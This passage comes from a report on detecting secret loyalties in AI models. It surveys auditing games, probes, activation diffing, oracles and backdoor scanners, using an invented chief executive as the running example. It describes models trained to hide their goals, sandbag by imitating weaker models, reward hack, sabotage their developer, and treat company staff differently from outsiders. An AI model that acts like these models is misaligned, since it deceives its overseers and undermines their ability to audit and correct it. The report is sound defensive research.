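When Petri was given the name but not the condition, swapping names revealed nothing, because the model hardly ever acted for A either. A matched control can show whom a model favours once an auditor has found the conditions under which it favours someone, but it doesn't help her find those conditions.

The choice of control matters too. The researchers trained another version of the middle-sized model without examples of when to refuse, and it acted for politicians other than A in 19% of conversations, or perhaps 13% after allowing for grading errors. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations for one of these politicians and 0 of 11 for another. It did this most often for politicians who resembled A.

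Suppose Garrow's model has a loyalty that spills over in the same way. The engineer needs to use both other technology executives and someone like a retired nurse as controls. If she compares him only with the executives, the model may favour them all, and she'll see no difference. If she compares him only with the nurse, she may mistake a general deference to rich businessmen for a loyalty to him.

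### When an innocent model looks loyal

A test without a control can be misleading. The untrained version of the smallest model gave in to pressure, so it looked loyal in 70% of Petri's fully informed audits, compared with 40% for the trained version.

In one exchange, the untrained model advised against violence, but it suggested something harmful after Petri's fictional user complained that its ideas were too slow and weak. Lamerton and Roger think that training the loyal versions to refuse when the circumstances were wrong made them behave better in general.

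A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move someone's opinion. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the suspicion is false. For one loyal-looking audit of the smallest model:

0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the model is loyal to A, or odds of 1 to 9. An alarm multiplies those odds by 0.57, which lowers the chance to about 6%. If the audit had found nothing, the odds would have doubled (0.60 / 0.30) and the chance would have risen to 18%. Taken literally, these results mean she should suspect the model less after an alarm than after a clean audit. But with only 20 audits of each version, the true alarm rates could well be equal, so it is safer to conclude that a loyal-looking answer from this model is almost worthless as evidence.

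A matched control makes the evidence stronger. Suppose she runs the same audit for A and for another politician, and the model helps A's supporter but refuses the other's. An innocent model that helps 70% of the time, whatever the name, would produce this result in 0.70 × 0.30, or 21%, of pairs. Assume that a loyal model helps 40% of the time for A and 5% for the other politician. It would produce the result in 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%, of pairs. The result is therefore 1.8 times as likely with a loyal model, which raises her probability that the model is loyal from 10% to about 17%. If five independent pairs all came out this way, it would rise to almost 70%.

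Direct questioning also produces false alarms, because models often respond to leading questions by inventing a hidden loyalty. In the tests that used the simple techniques, the grading program flagged 106 answers, but only 71 survived the researchers' check, and none of those came from the untrained models. The researchers could recognise a false confession because they knew the real loyalty. An engineer who asks a model whether it secretly serves Garrow, and is told yes, has nothing to check the answer against.

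### How many suspects, and how many circumstances?

Most auditors won't begin with a particular beneficiary in mind, but Banerjee argues that they could test every plausible one. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, made up of senior officials in the United States, allied countries and hostile states, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to training infrastructure would bring the number to between 500 and 2,000. He considers either list short enough to test.

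Lamerton and Roger agree that an auditor could search this way, but point out that she would have to test every candidate under every plausible activation condition. In their example, each combination might need 20 Petri audits, and they conclude that brute force is "computationally prohibitive" for even a moderately broad search.

The table assumes 100 possible conditions, which is an invented number. The last column also assumes that an innocent model gives a loyal-looking answer 10% of the time, and that the auditor investigates any combination with at least eight such answers out of 20.

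| Candidates | Combinations | Audits needed | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Garrow alone** | 100 | 2,000 | 0.04 |
| **25 high-priority candidates** | 2,500 | 50,000 | 1 |
| **500 insiders and others** | 50,000 | 1 million | 21 |
| **2,000 insiders and others** | 200,000 | 4 million | 83 |

If the true combination produces loyal answers 40% of the time, this rule detects it only 58% of the time. A lower threshold would detect it more often but produce many more false alarms.

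OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks to test Astra, so a frontier company could probably afford 50,000 audits, although an audit with many turns may cost more than a replay. Four million would be a serious expense, and someone would have to look into the 83 false alarms. An engineer working in her spare time couldn't run even 50,000 unless she automated them, because at 50 conversations a day they would take her 1,000 days. Checking only Garrow would take 40 days, or 80 if she ran a control for each conversation.

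The weakest assumption is that there are only 100 possible conditions. The experimental loyalty appeared only when the user was extreme, wanted to do something in the real world that would help A, and seemed genuine rather than like a researcher probing the model. If a condition can be any combination of three out of 100 features, there are 161,700 possible conditions, and testing 25 candidates would take about 81 million audits.

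An auditor can shorten the search by including several features in one conversation. Lamerton and Roger suggest ranking candidates by how likely they are and pruning the conditions by similarity in meaning. Having a named suspect also helps, because the auditor can look where the suspect stands to gain. Garrow, for example, might gain a great deal from a biased board paper but nothing from a biased geography quiz. Banerjee similarly says that secret loyalties would probably require fairly specific and predictable kinds of misbehaviour.

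Banerjee seems right that names are the easier half of the problem, at least if the principal is on his list of 25. A rich investor outside the company wouldn't be. Some loyalties may also have no conditions to list. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* mainly concerns models that pursue the principal's interests continuously, using their own judgement about each situation, without a trigger.

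### Small models and a blatant loyalty

The experiment's largest model has 32 billion parameters and is far less capable than current frontier models. Greater capability could make a secret loyalty harder or easier to detect. In their early tests, Lamerton and Roger found that the largest model was the most precise in limiting its loyalty to the right person and circumstances, but they thought this might also make the loyalty easier to detect.

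A frontier model would probably refuse nearly all requests for help with political violence, so an auditor would get fewer false alarms than with the smallest Qwen model. But a model loyal to a chief executive would more likely show it in mild ways, such as softening a criticism. Models without a secret loyalty often do this too, so the false alarms could return.

The loyalty also covered only one kind of harmful behaviour, fixed in advance, and often failed to appear in conversations unlike those used in training. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could fix this. A more dependable loyalty would be more useful to the principal, but it would also be easier to recognise for an auditor who found the circumstances that trigger it.

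### What an engineer could try in the chat window

With chat access alone, the engineer can't write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format, which rules out most of the simple techniques. She can still ask the model directly about a loyalty to Garrow. This takes almost no effort, and it worked about as well as any other simple technique once auditors knew the name. She should ask about several other people too, because the experimental model sometimes gave what seemed to be confessions to the wrong loyalty. Even a confession would only give her something to investigate, and a denial would be very weak evidence that the model has no such loyalty.

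Realistic tasks are more promising. She could list situations in which Garrow has something at stake, such as a critical news story, a vote on his pay or a choice between his fund and a rival's. For each one, she would write a normal work request, attach the usual documents, and make copies that change only the name. She might use the head of a similar company in one copy and an invented person with no public record in another. The invented person is useful because the model's training data may include facts about the real executives that justify different answers.

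Several precautions would make the results more trustworthy:

- She should start a new conversation each time and turn off any memory feature, so that earlier questions don't influence later answers.
- She should decide before she starts what counts as a favourable answer, such as leaving out the most damaging fact.
- Someone else should grade the answers with the names removed, because a person who suspects Garrow will tend to find what she is looking for. Another company's model could do this too.
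- If one situation shows a difference, she should test it again with fresh conversations. Someone who tries 20 situations at the usual 5% threshold should expect one false alarm.

How many conversations she needs depends on how strongly the model favours Garrow. If it leaves out the damaging fact 30% of the time normally and 60% of the time for him, about 40 conversations with each name will usually reveal the difference. If the rate for Garrow is 40%, she needs about 360 with each. She could manage 40 in an afternoon or two, but she would want a script for 360, or help from colleagues who share her suspicion.

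If the difference persists, she can give the same requests to an older version of the model and to a competitor's model. If all the models favour Garrow equally, the likely explanation is something about him in their shared training data. If only her company's newest model favours him, a change in its training or system prompt becomes more likely.

If the engineer finds nothing, she has ruled out little more than a strong preference in the situations she tried. In the experiment, auditors who knew the beneficiary's name but not the condition got no result in most attempts, even though they knew for certain that the model had a loyalty.

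A repeatable difference would give her a reason to go to a colleague who can read the training data. An automated screen of that data in the same experiment did find some of the planted examples.

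## How much does success depend on the access auditors are given?

More access usually helps auditors, but not always. In one large experiment, an AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its hidden behaviour about a third of the time. With the best tool, it succeeded more than half the time, but tools that read the model's internals did little better than chat alone and sometimes worse.

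### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access, as software testers do, and adds a fourth category called outside-the-box access. The table matches all four to employees, and its last column is a guess based on how the jobs usually work.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Employees who probably have it |
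|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | Send inputs and read outputs | Nearly everyone |
| **Grey-box** | Also see some internal information, such as how probable the model considered each word | Many researchers, and some engineers who run the model for products |
| **White-box** | Also read the weights and activations, and retrain the model | Interpretability and post-training researchers, mostly on experimental copies |
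| **Outside-the-box** | Read training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests | Data engineers and post-training researchers, each for their own part of the work |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds. A person can have a model's complete weights without knowing anything about its training data, and vice versa.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A model can receive so many possible inputs that the results depend on testers' guesses about which ones matter. Testers also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault. This is a bigger problem if the head of the company installed the loyalty, because he could probably find out what the company's own tests contain.

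*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. It reasons that such an audit examines the actual system, so the results must reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over reading documents about a model, but it assumes that the model behaves the same way in an audit as in use, which may not be true of a model that can tell when it is being evaluated.

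Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which would let more people examine a model without making it easier to steal. The auditor can run any process on the model, including retraining, but can't copy the weights.

### Three teams out of four

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams of human researchers investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and had been trained not to reveal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective.

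This is encouraging, but four attempts on one model can't give a reliable success rate. The game also included no harmless models built to look suspicious, so it didn't test whether the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

People who know the answer can't play the game again, so Anthropic later gave it to an AI agent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. It solved the game in 13% of runs. It often settled on an early theory and kept pursuing it. When software ran many of these agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so these figures may overstate its ability.

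Success depended mainly on interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. Few employees would have access to both the tools and the data, so an interpretability researcher and a data engineer would probably have to work together.

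### When auditors suspect the wrong models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made a harder game that did include innocent models. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example so that a dangerous model appears harmless. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a particular cue. The other three were innocent, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to mislead the auditors.

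A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging. It could compare each one with a small model it knew to be honest. For the first 160 person-hours, it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. For another 80 person-hours, it could also retrain the models. The table shows the blue team's estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

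| Model | What it really was | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| **Oak** | Sandbagging on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| **Baobab** | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| **Maple** | Innocent, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| **Yew** | Innocent, a disguised copy of the small honest model | 95% | 95% |

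The blue team classified one model correctly at first and two by the end. Midway, it was confident that Cedar was the only model a company should deploy. Its stated probabilities were probably too extreme because the rules rewarded confident accusations, but the direction of the errors is still striking.

Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained both sandbagging models to imitate a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The auditors made the opposite error with Yew, which was the trusted comparison model with some extra layers that did nothing. They expected a larger model to be more capable, so when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, they suspected it of failing on purpose.

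Different prompts worked no better. Even irrelevant ones, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised an innocent model's score. The probes pointed to Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them.

Retraining was the most useful method. The blue team trained a model on one correct solution from a test and measured how much its score on the whole test improved. Cedar's score improved so much that the team changed its mind about Cedar. Later analysis found that the same method would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points, but the team had run out of time to try it. Some innocent models also improved, so retraining would still have produced false alarms.

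In an easier trial game, the blue team had caught one of two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours without accusing any innocent ones. The final game shows what can happen when someone skilled is trying to fool the auditors, which is reasonable to assume of a secret loyalty. The two games involved only one team and ten models, too few to estimate how often auditors would fail.

### Retraining to find a loyalty

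An engineer couldn't simply copy the blue team's best method to look for a secret loyalty, because it relies on correct answers. On a mathematics test, she can train the model on one correct answer and see whether that unlocks hidden ability, but a board paper about Garrow, the invented chief executive, has no single correct version.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use retraining without correct answers. The researchers train a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let training change only a small share, usually 3 to 25%, of the numbers it would normally adjust. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form tends to pick it up faster than one that doesn't. If training can change too many of the numbers, both models learn the behaviour easily and the difference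 disappears.

They tried this on five small models, each with a fault that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack couldn't distinguish these models from honest versions, but limited retraining could in all five cases. It also distinguished seven models in the AuditBench collection from a clean model, using examples related to the hidden behaviour but not exactly matching it.

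A post-training researcher who suspected a loyalty to Garrow could write a few hundred answers that blatantly favour him, train copies of the newest model and an older one on those answers, and see which learned faster. She would need to repeat this with answers that favour another executive, because the newest model might learn any kind of favouritism faster. She wouldn't have to guess the activation condition, which was the hardest part of the search with prompts. The work on the AuditBench models took about 72 hours on one advanced chip, though a frontier model would need far more computing power.

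But she would need permission to retrain a copy, and she would need to already suspect Garrow. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. A positive result also wouldn't tell her when the loyalty appears. AuditBench includes a model with a secret loyalty, but it wasn't among the seven. Kane and colleagues chose those seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly.

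### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

AuditBench is a collection of 56 models for comparing auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to disclose it, giving four versions per behaviour.

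The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

When the investigator could only chat with the model and write its system prompts, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. This tool had a second AI system write up to 100 varied openings at a time, which the model continued as plain text, without the chat format. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat.

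None of the tools that read or altered the models' internals did as well as this. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and lowered it slightly on models with stronger training against confession. One tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3% because it often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

These results complicate Casper and colleagues' argument but don't refute it. The investigator couldn't retrain the models or search their training data, the forms of access that helped most in the other two games. And although Sheshadri and colleagues classify the best tool as black-box, it doesn't work in an ordinary chat window.

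How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as the investigator's tools. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and whose later training explicitly penalised confessions. In that group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone installing a secret loyalty has good reason to make the model resemble the hardest group, so 22.2% is probably the more relevant figure.

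The scoring was generous in that it didn't penalize wrong guesses made alongside a correct one. An engineer who reported ten theories about a model, nine of them wrong, would not convince her manager. But the scoring also gave no credit for partly correct answers. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which uses the same scoring, notes that a conclusion such as "the model seems biased" counts as a failure. For an employee, that vague conclusion would be useful and might start a proper investigation.

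### The model that favours Russia and the model that favours staff

One of the 14 behaviours is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests that appears when the model discusses policy. Ordinary prompting often fails to bring this behaviour out, according to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, and the investigator can't identify something it never sees. It could easily identify flattery, which appears in nearly every answer.

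Even this loyalty is probably easier to find than Garrow's would be. Many people would think to ask a model about Russia, and they could compare its answers with those of other models. Sheshadri and colleagues also used the behaviour, along with five others, to refine their auditing tools, so it isn't a fully independent test of those tools.

Another model praises the work of Anthropic researchers whatever its quality and treats everyone else normally. With chat alone, the investigator rarely discovered this, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped. The investigator succeeded by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems", because its training conversations had included such users. The investigator then sent those messages to the model, compared the answers with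 those other users got and saw the favouritism. This worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, both of which had the weaker training against confession.

This matters for employees because they rely heavily on their own experience of the model. A researcher at Anthropic who used it every day would get warm comments on every draft and might conclude that the model was pleasant or that she wrote well. She would notice nothing wrong unless she saw an outsider get a harsher reply to the same draft.

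A secret loyalty could exploit such a difference. If a model could recognise the company's staff by their accounts, their code or their jargon, it might be fair about Garrow with them and favour him with everyone else. Employees' thousands of conversations with a new model would then reveal very little. An engineer could check by asking the same questions from a personal account, without mentioning where she works. But she would have to wait until the model was public, and the check would fail if the model recognised her in some other way.

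### Seeing the evidence and missing the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence of a hidden behaviour without helping the investigator identify it. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a tool for having the model continue plain text, the investigator never used it.

Tools could also distract the investigator. When it had summaries of audits by Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9%, although the summaries helped with some behaviours that appear only over several turns.

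The hardest step was thinking of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that did nothing except pass the given tests. An interpretability tool showed that the model was processing something related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became wildly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator called it sycophancy, a well-known fault in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

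An engineer who noticed that the model was gentle with Garrow could easily make the same mistake, calling it sycophantic and looking no further.

### How far do these results apply to employees?

The experiment closest to an employee's situation took place inside Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files or breaking code, and mixed them with two innocent versions. The auditor was Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who does similar work in the company's real pre-release audits. He had access to about 2,100 test conversations produced by Petri. Within two hours, he classified all five models correctly and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company at more than 97%.

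Without Bowman, the automated audit would have caught only one of the three models. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, which its summaries of individual conversations almost always included but its overall report omitted. The average scores hid the sabotage because even the innocent models often behaved erratically. Bowman found it by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. Anthropic has used automated auditing agents in its assessments of Claude models since Claude 4, so it matters that someone also reads the transcripts. An ordinary engineer could do that if the company gave her access to them.

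These models were much easier to catch than a secret loyalty should be. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to hide their goals, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". Deleting files is also more obvious misconduct than writing a summary that favors whoever the model is secretly loyal to.

Auditors in all these games also knew that something might be hidden. In AuditBench every model had a planted behaviour, so suspecting one was always correct. An engineer has to allow for the likelihood that her company's model has no secret loyalty. Suppose an audit flags 90% of secretly loyal models and 10% of the rest. If two models in five are secretly loyal, as in Taylor and colleagues' game, a flagged model has an 86% chance of being secretly loyal. If only one in a hundred is, the chance falls to 8%. That would still justify further investigation,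 but her colleagues would have good reason to doubt her.

Time and permission are just as important. The blue team in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models and still didn't finish. An engineer who could spare two hours a week would need more than two years to do that much work. She might also have to explain, possibly to a manager who reports to the chief executive, why she was running thousands of odd prompts about him.

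Unlike most of these auditors, though, she knows the company. She may know that Garrow is about to face a difficult board vote, which team changed the training data last month, and how the previous model normally answered. That could help her think of the right explanation, which was the step the AI investigator found hardest.

Her knowledge would help less if the loyalty were strategic. The AuditBench models behaved as they had been trained to, without judging whether that was safe. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a model that recognised the audit might show her only good behaviour. The remaining evidence would then be in its weights, its training data and the records of how people made it.

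## Can tools that read the model's internals reveal a loyalty?

Tools that read a model's internals could probably reveal a crude loyalty, at least to an employee who has access to the weights and some idea of what to look for. Researchers have used such tools to find hidden triggers, secret words and the subject of a model's latest training. But most of this work was on small models with one planted fault. A tool can also find something unusual in a model that relates to a particular person without showing that the model works for him.

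### Knowing about someone and working for him

A model can encode many facts about Garrow, the invented chief executive, without favouring him. A loyal model needs such facts too, because it can't deliberately promote his fund unless it has learned that he owns it. Finding many facts about Garrow in a model's activations is therefore very weak evidence that the model is loyal.

The loyal model differs in how it chooses its answers. As a simplification, suppose a model gives whichever answer scores highest on:

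usefulness to the user + w × benefit to Garrow

A model that knows about Garrow can estimate the benefit to him. It is loyal to him if w, the weight it gives that benefit, is above zero and higher than the weight it gives anyone else's. An honest model may work out exactly how a board vote would affect him, perhaps because a user asked, and still have a w of zero.

A real model probably contains nothing so tidy. It might only have learned to soften criticism when Garrow's name comes up, without estimating any benefit to him. Either way, the investigator needs evidence that information about Garrow changes the model's choices in his favour, and that similar information about someone else wouldn't do the same for that person. Garrow's fame makes this harder, because a model trained on thousands of articles about him will process his name differently from an obscure person's, whether or not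 it is loyal.

### Building a probe

A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a fitted number and adds up the results. Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to build one for Garrow.

1. She writes 200 work requests, such as summarising a critical news story. She makes two copies of each, one about Garrow and one about Ellery, the invented head of a similar company.
2. She runs the model on all 400 and records the activations at one of its middle layers, just before it starts to answer. Each record, h, is a list of several thousand numbers.
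3. She averages the records for each man and subtracts one average from the other: d = average h for Garrow − average h for Ellery. The result is a direction, which describes how the activations shift when a request concerns Garrow.
4. She writes 100 new requests and calculates d · h for each, multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. If the total is closer to the average for Garrow's requests than to the average for Ellery's, the probe classifies the request as being about Garrow.

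Suppose the probe classifies 99 of the 100 correctly. This shows that the model represents whom a request is about, as any competent model would since the name is in the text, but not that it favours Garrow or uses this direction when generating text.

A more useful contrast would use requests about a dozen other people, half of which openly instruct the model to protect the person named. The direction between the model's activations on the two halves should correspond roughly to protecting someone. She could then test that direction on requests about Garrow and Ellery that contain no such instruction. If Garrow's requests consistently score higher, the model's activations resemble those of a model instructed to protect him, which would be a real lead.

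That direction might accompany the favouritism without causing it. To check, she could remove the direction from the activations while the model writes. If the model then treats the two men alike, the direction probably influences its behaviour.

### Catching a sleeper agent in the act

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried linear probes on sleeper agents, the models that behave well until a cue such as a certain year appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the probes detected the hidden behaviour even when the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a probe had a more than 99% chance of ranking an input that was about to cause misbehaviour above one that wasn't.

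A researcher can build such a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe reacts only when the trigger is in the input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that such methods require prompts that activate the backdoor, which an investigator usually won't have. A company could avoid this problem by running the probe on real conversations, where the loyalty must eventually appear.

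The probe would also raise false alarms. Suppose customers have ten million conversations a day, the model acts for Garrow in one in 10,000, and the probe flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. Each day it flags 990 conversations in which the model acts for Garrow and about 100,000 in which it doesn't. Nobody could find the loyalty by reading them all, but comparing the share of conversations flagged on each subject might reveal it. If 2,000 of the day's conversations concern Garrow's fund and the model is loyal in half of them, the probe flags about 50% of conversations on that subject and 1% on most others.

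A loyalty might also leave a fainter signal than these sleeper agents did. The sleeper agents switched from good conduct to plainly bad conduct, but a model with a secret loyalty might only leave one paragraph out of a summary, which is nearly the same work as writing an honest one.

### Features that detect and features that control

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. They might find one for French, one for legal threats and, if Garrow is famous enough, one for him.

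*LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why a Garrow feature would be weak evidence of a loyalty. Researchers at the French institute Inria studied models with one and eight billion parameters in which a fixed trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch, and activating some of them could cause it without the trigger.

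An engineer who found a feature that responds to Garrow would likewise need to remove it and see whether the model treated him differently. Even if it did, the reason might just be that the model no longer recognised him. She would want to find a feature whose removal changes how the model treats him without erasing its knowledge of him.

She would also have to find the right feature. The Inria researchers knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it. Without that comparison, she would have a very long list of features and little idea where to start. This may partly explain why tools that read the model's internals rarely beat simple chat in AuditBench.

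### Comparing the model with its earlier self

If the engineer has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training, she can compare the two. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 models that had each been fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts, recorded both models' activations for the first five tokens (words or parts of words) and averaged the differences between them.

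The researchers read the average difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that made the model output the words the difference most resembled. Second, they amplified it and added it to the activations while the model wrote. They tried this on a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, using a difference computed from random web text unrelated to finance. When they asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and tripling your risk.

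An AI investigator that had these results and could ask both versions five questions identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An investigator limited to chat did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first investigator gave a largely complete description for only 30% of the models, and the chat-only investigator did so for 1%.

The most relevant of the 33 to secret loyalties is a model that came to express a love of cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Someone reading those numbers would have found no mention of cats, but the comparison produced the word "cat". The comparison might likewise give an engineer Garrow's name, even if the engineer had never suspected him.

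But the name could appear because the company had recently trained the model on news about its industry. Of the 33 models, 20 had been trained on false facts, such as wrong advice about baking cakes. The method's success with those models is evidence that it can find new knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it can find a new loyalty.

### Asking another model to read the activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. In each, the oracle had to answer a question about a model's system prompt, say whether a statement was true, or predict the words before or after the ones that had produced the activations. Training took about 90 hours on one advanced chip for a model with 70 billion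 parameters.

The oracles were then tested on models that concealed information. Some of these models gave players hints about a hidden word without saying it. The oracle named the word from the activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read internals. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including methods that used only prompts.

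Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on invented biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. They asked the oracle questions such as what that person's favourite food was. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle was therefore recovering some information that wasn't in the prompt, but a model can know facts about a person without being loyal to that person.

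An engineer could ask an oracle whose interests the assistant is protecting, but she should be wary of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may simply reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. If the request names Garrow, an oracle could name him too without detecting anything about the model's aims. The engineer would have to ask the same question about Ellery's requests, and about an older model's activations, before drawing any conclusion.

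### Scanning for a trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's weights. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so they often repeat them here, trigger included.
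2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures three things: whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, whether its answer becomes more predictable, and whether the answer departs from its usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

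The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code in response to a cue. Recovering part of the trigger was often enough. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers, and say that context-dependent triggers are beyond the scope of their study. If Garrow's model acts for him whenever it helps to prepare a board vote, there may be no phrase to find. The last step is also a problem, because the researchers detected insecure code with a program that checks for security flaws, and a scan for loyalty would need some comparable way to measure favouritism.

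The first step may be the most useful for an engineer, because if the model repeats some of the examples that made it loyal, she could read Garrow's name in them. Nobody has shown that this works on a frontier model, and the models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters.

An engineer might also narrow the search without finding the trigger itself. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* produces groups of prompts related to a hidden behaviour. In one model, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* switched off the safety training. The method produced a group of prompts about role-playing an archaic character, although none of them set off the behaviour. If it similarly produced a group about investment funds, she would know where to run her matched controls.

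### Retraining, and the model that favours Russia

Limited-parameter fine-tuning tests whether a model learns a suspected behaviour unusually quickly when training can change only a small share of its weights. It doesn't read activations, but it needs access to the weights or something close to it. Kane and colleagues considered 13 models from AuditBench for this method, including the one with a secret loyalty to Russia's interests.

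Before using the method, the researchers checked whether each model clearly showed its supposed behaviour. A model had to show it in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and the researchers had to be confident that this rate was at least 20 percentage points above an ordinary model's. The Russia-favouring model and five others failed this check, so the researchers never tried the method on them. Leaving them out makes sense for an experiment that needed clear cases, but engineers would most want help detecting loyalties too subtle to pass such a check.

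The closest case they did test was the model that gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. The examples had nothing to do with Anthropic. In one, a bookshop manager reports that a new window display brought in 9% fewer visitors, and the assistant enthusiastically recommends it anyway. The biased model picked up this behaviour more readily than the ordinary one. From that, an investigator could learn that the model was unusually ready to praise bad ideas, but not whose ideas it favoured.

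Comparing how quickly the model learned to favour Garrow and Ellery could still mislead an engineer. A model that already knows Garrow's companies, rivals and ambitions might learn to write in his favour faster because of that knowledge, even if it has no loyalty to him.

### Are the experimental models too easy?

The main objection to most of these results is that the researchers tested their tools on models with unusually obvious traces. Each model had been fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, often on thousands of similar examples, whereas a real company trains a model on many subjects at once. Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. They think the traces come from a kind of overfitting, in which the model represents a subject all the time because every training example contains it. They found few traces or none in models that had gone through ordinary, broad chat training.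 Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also made the traces much weaker.

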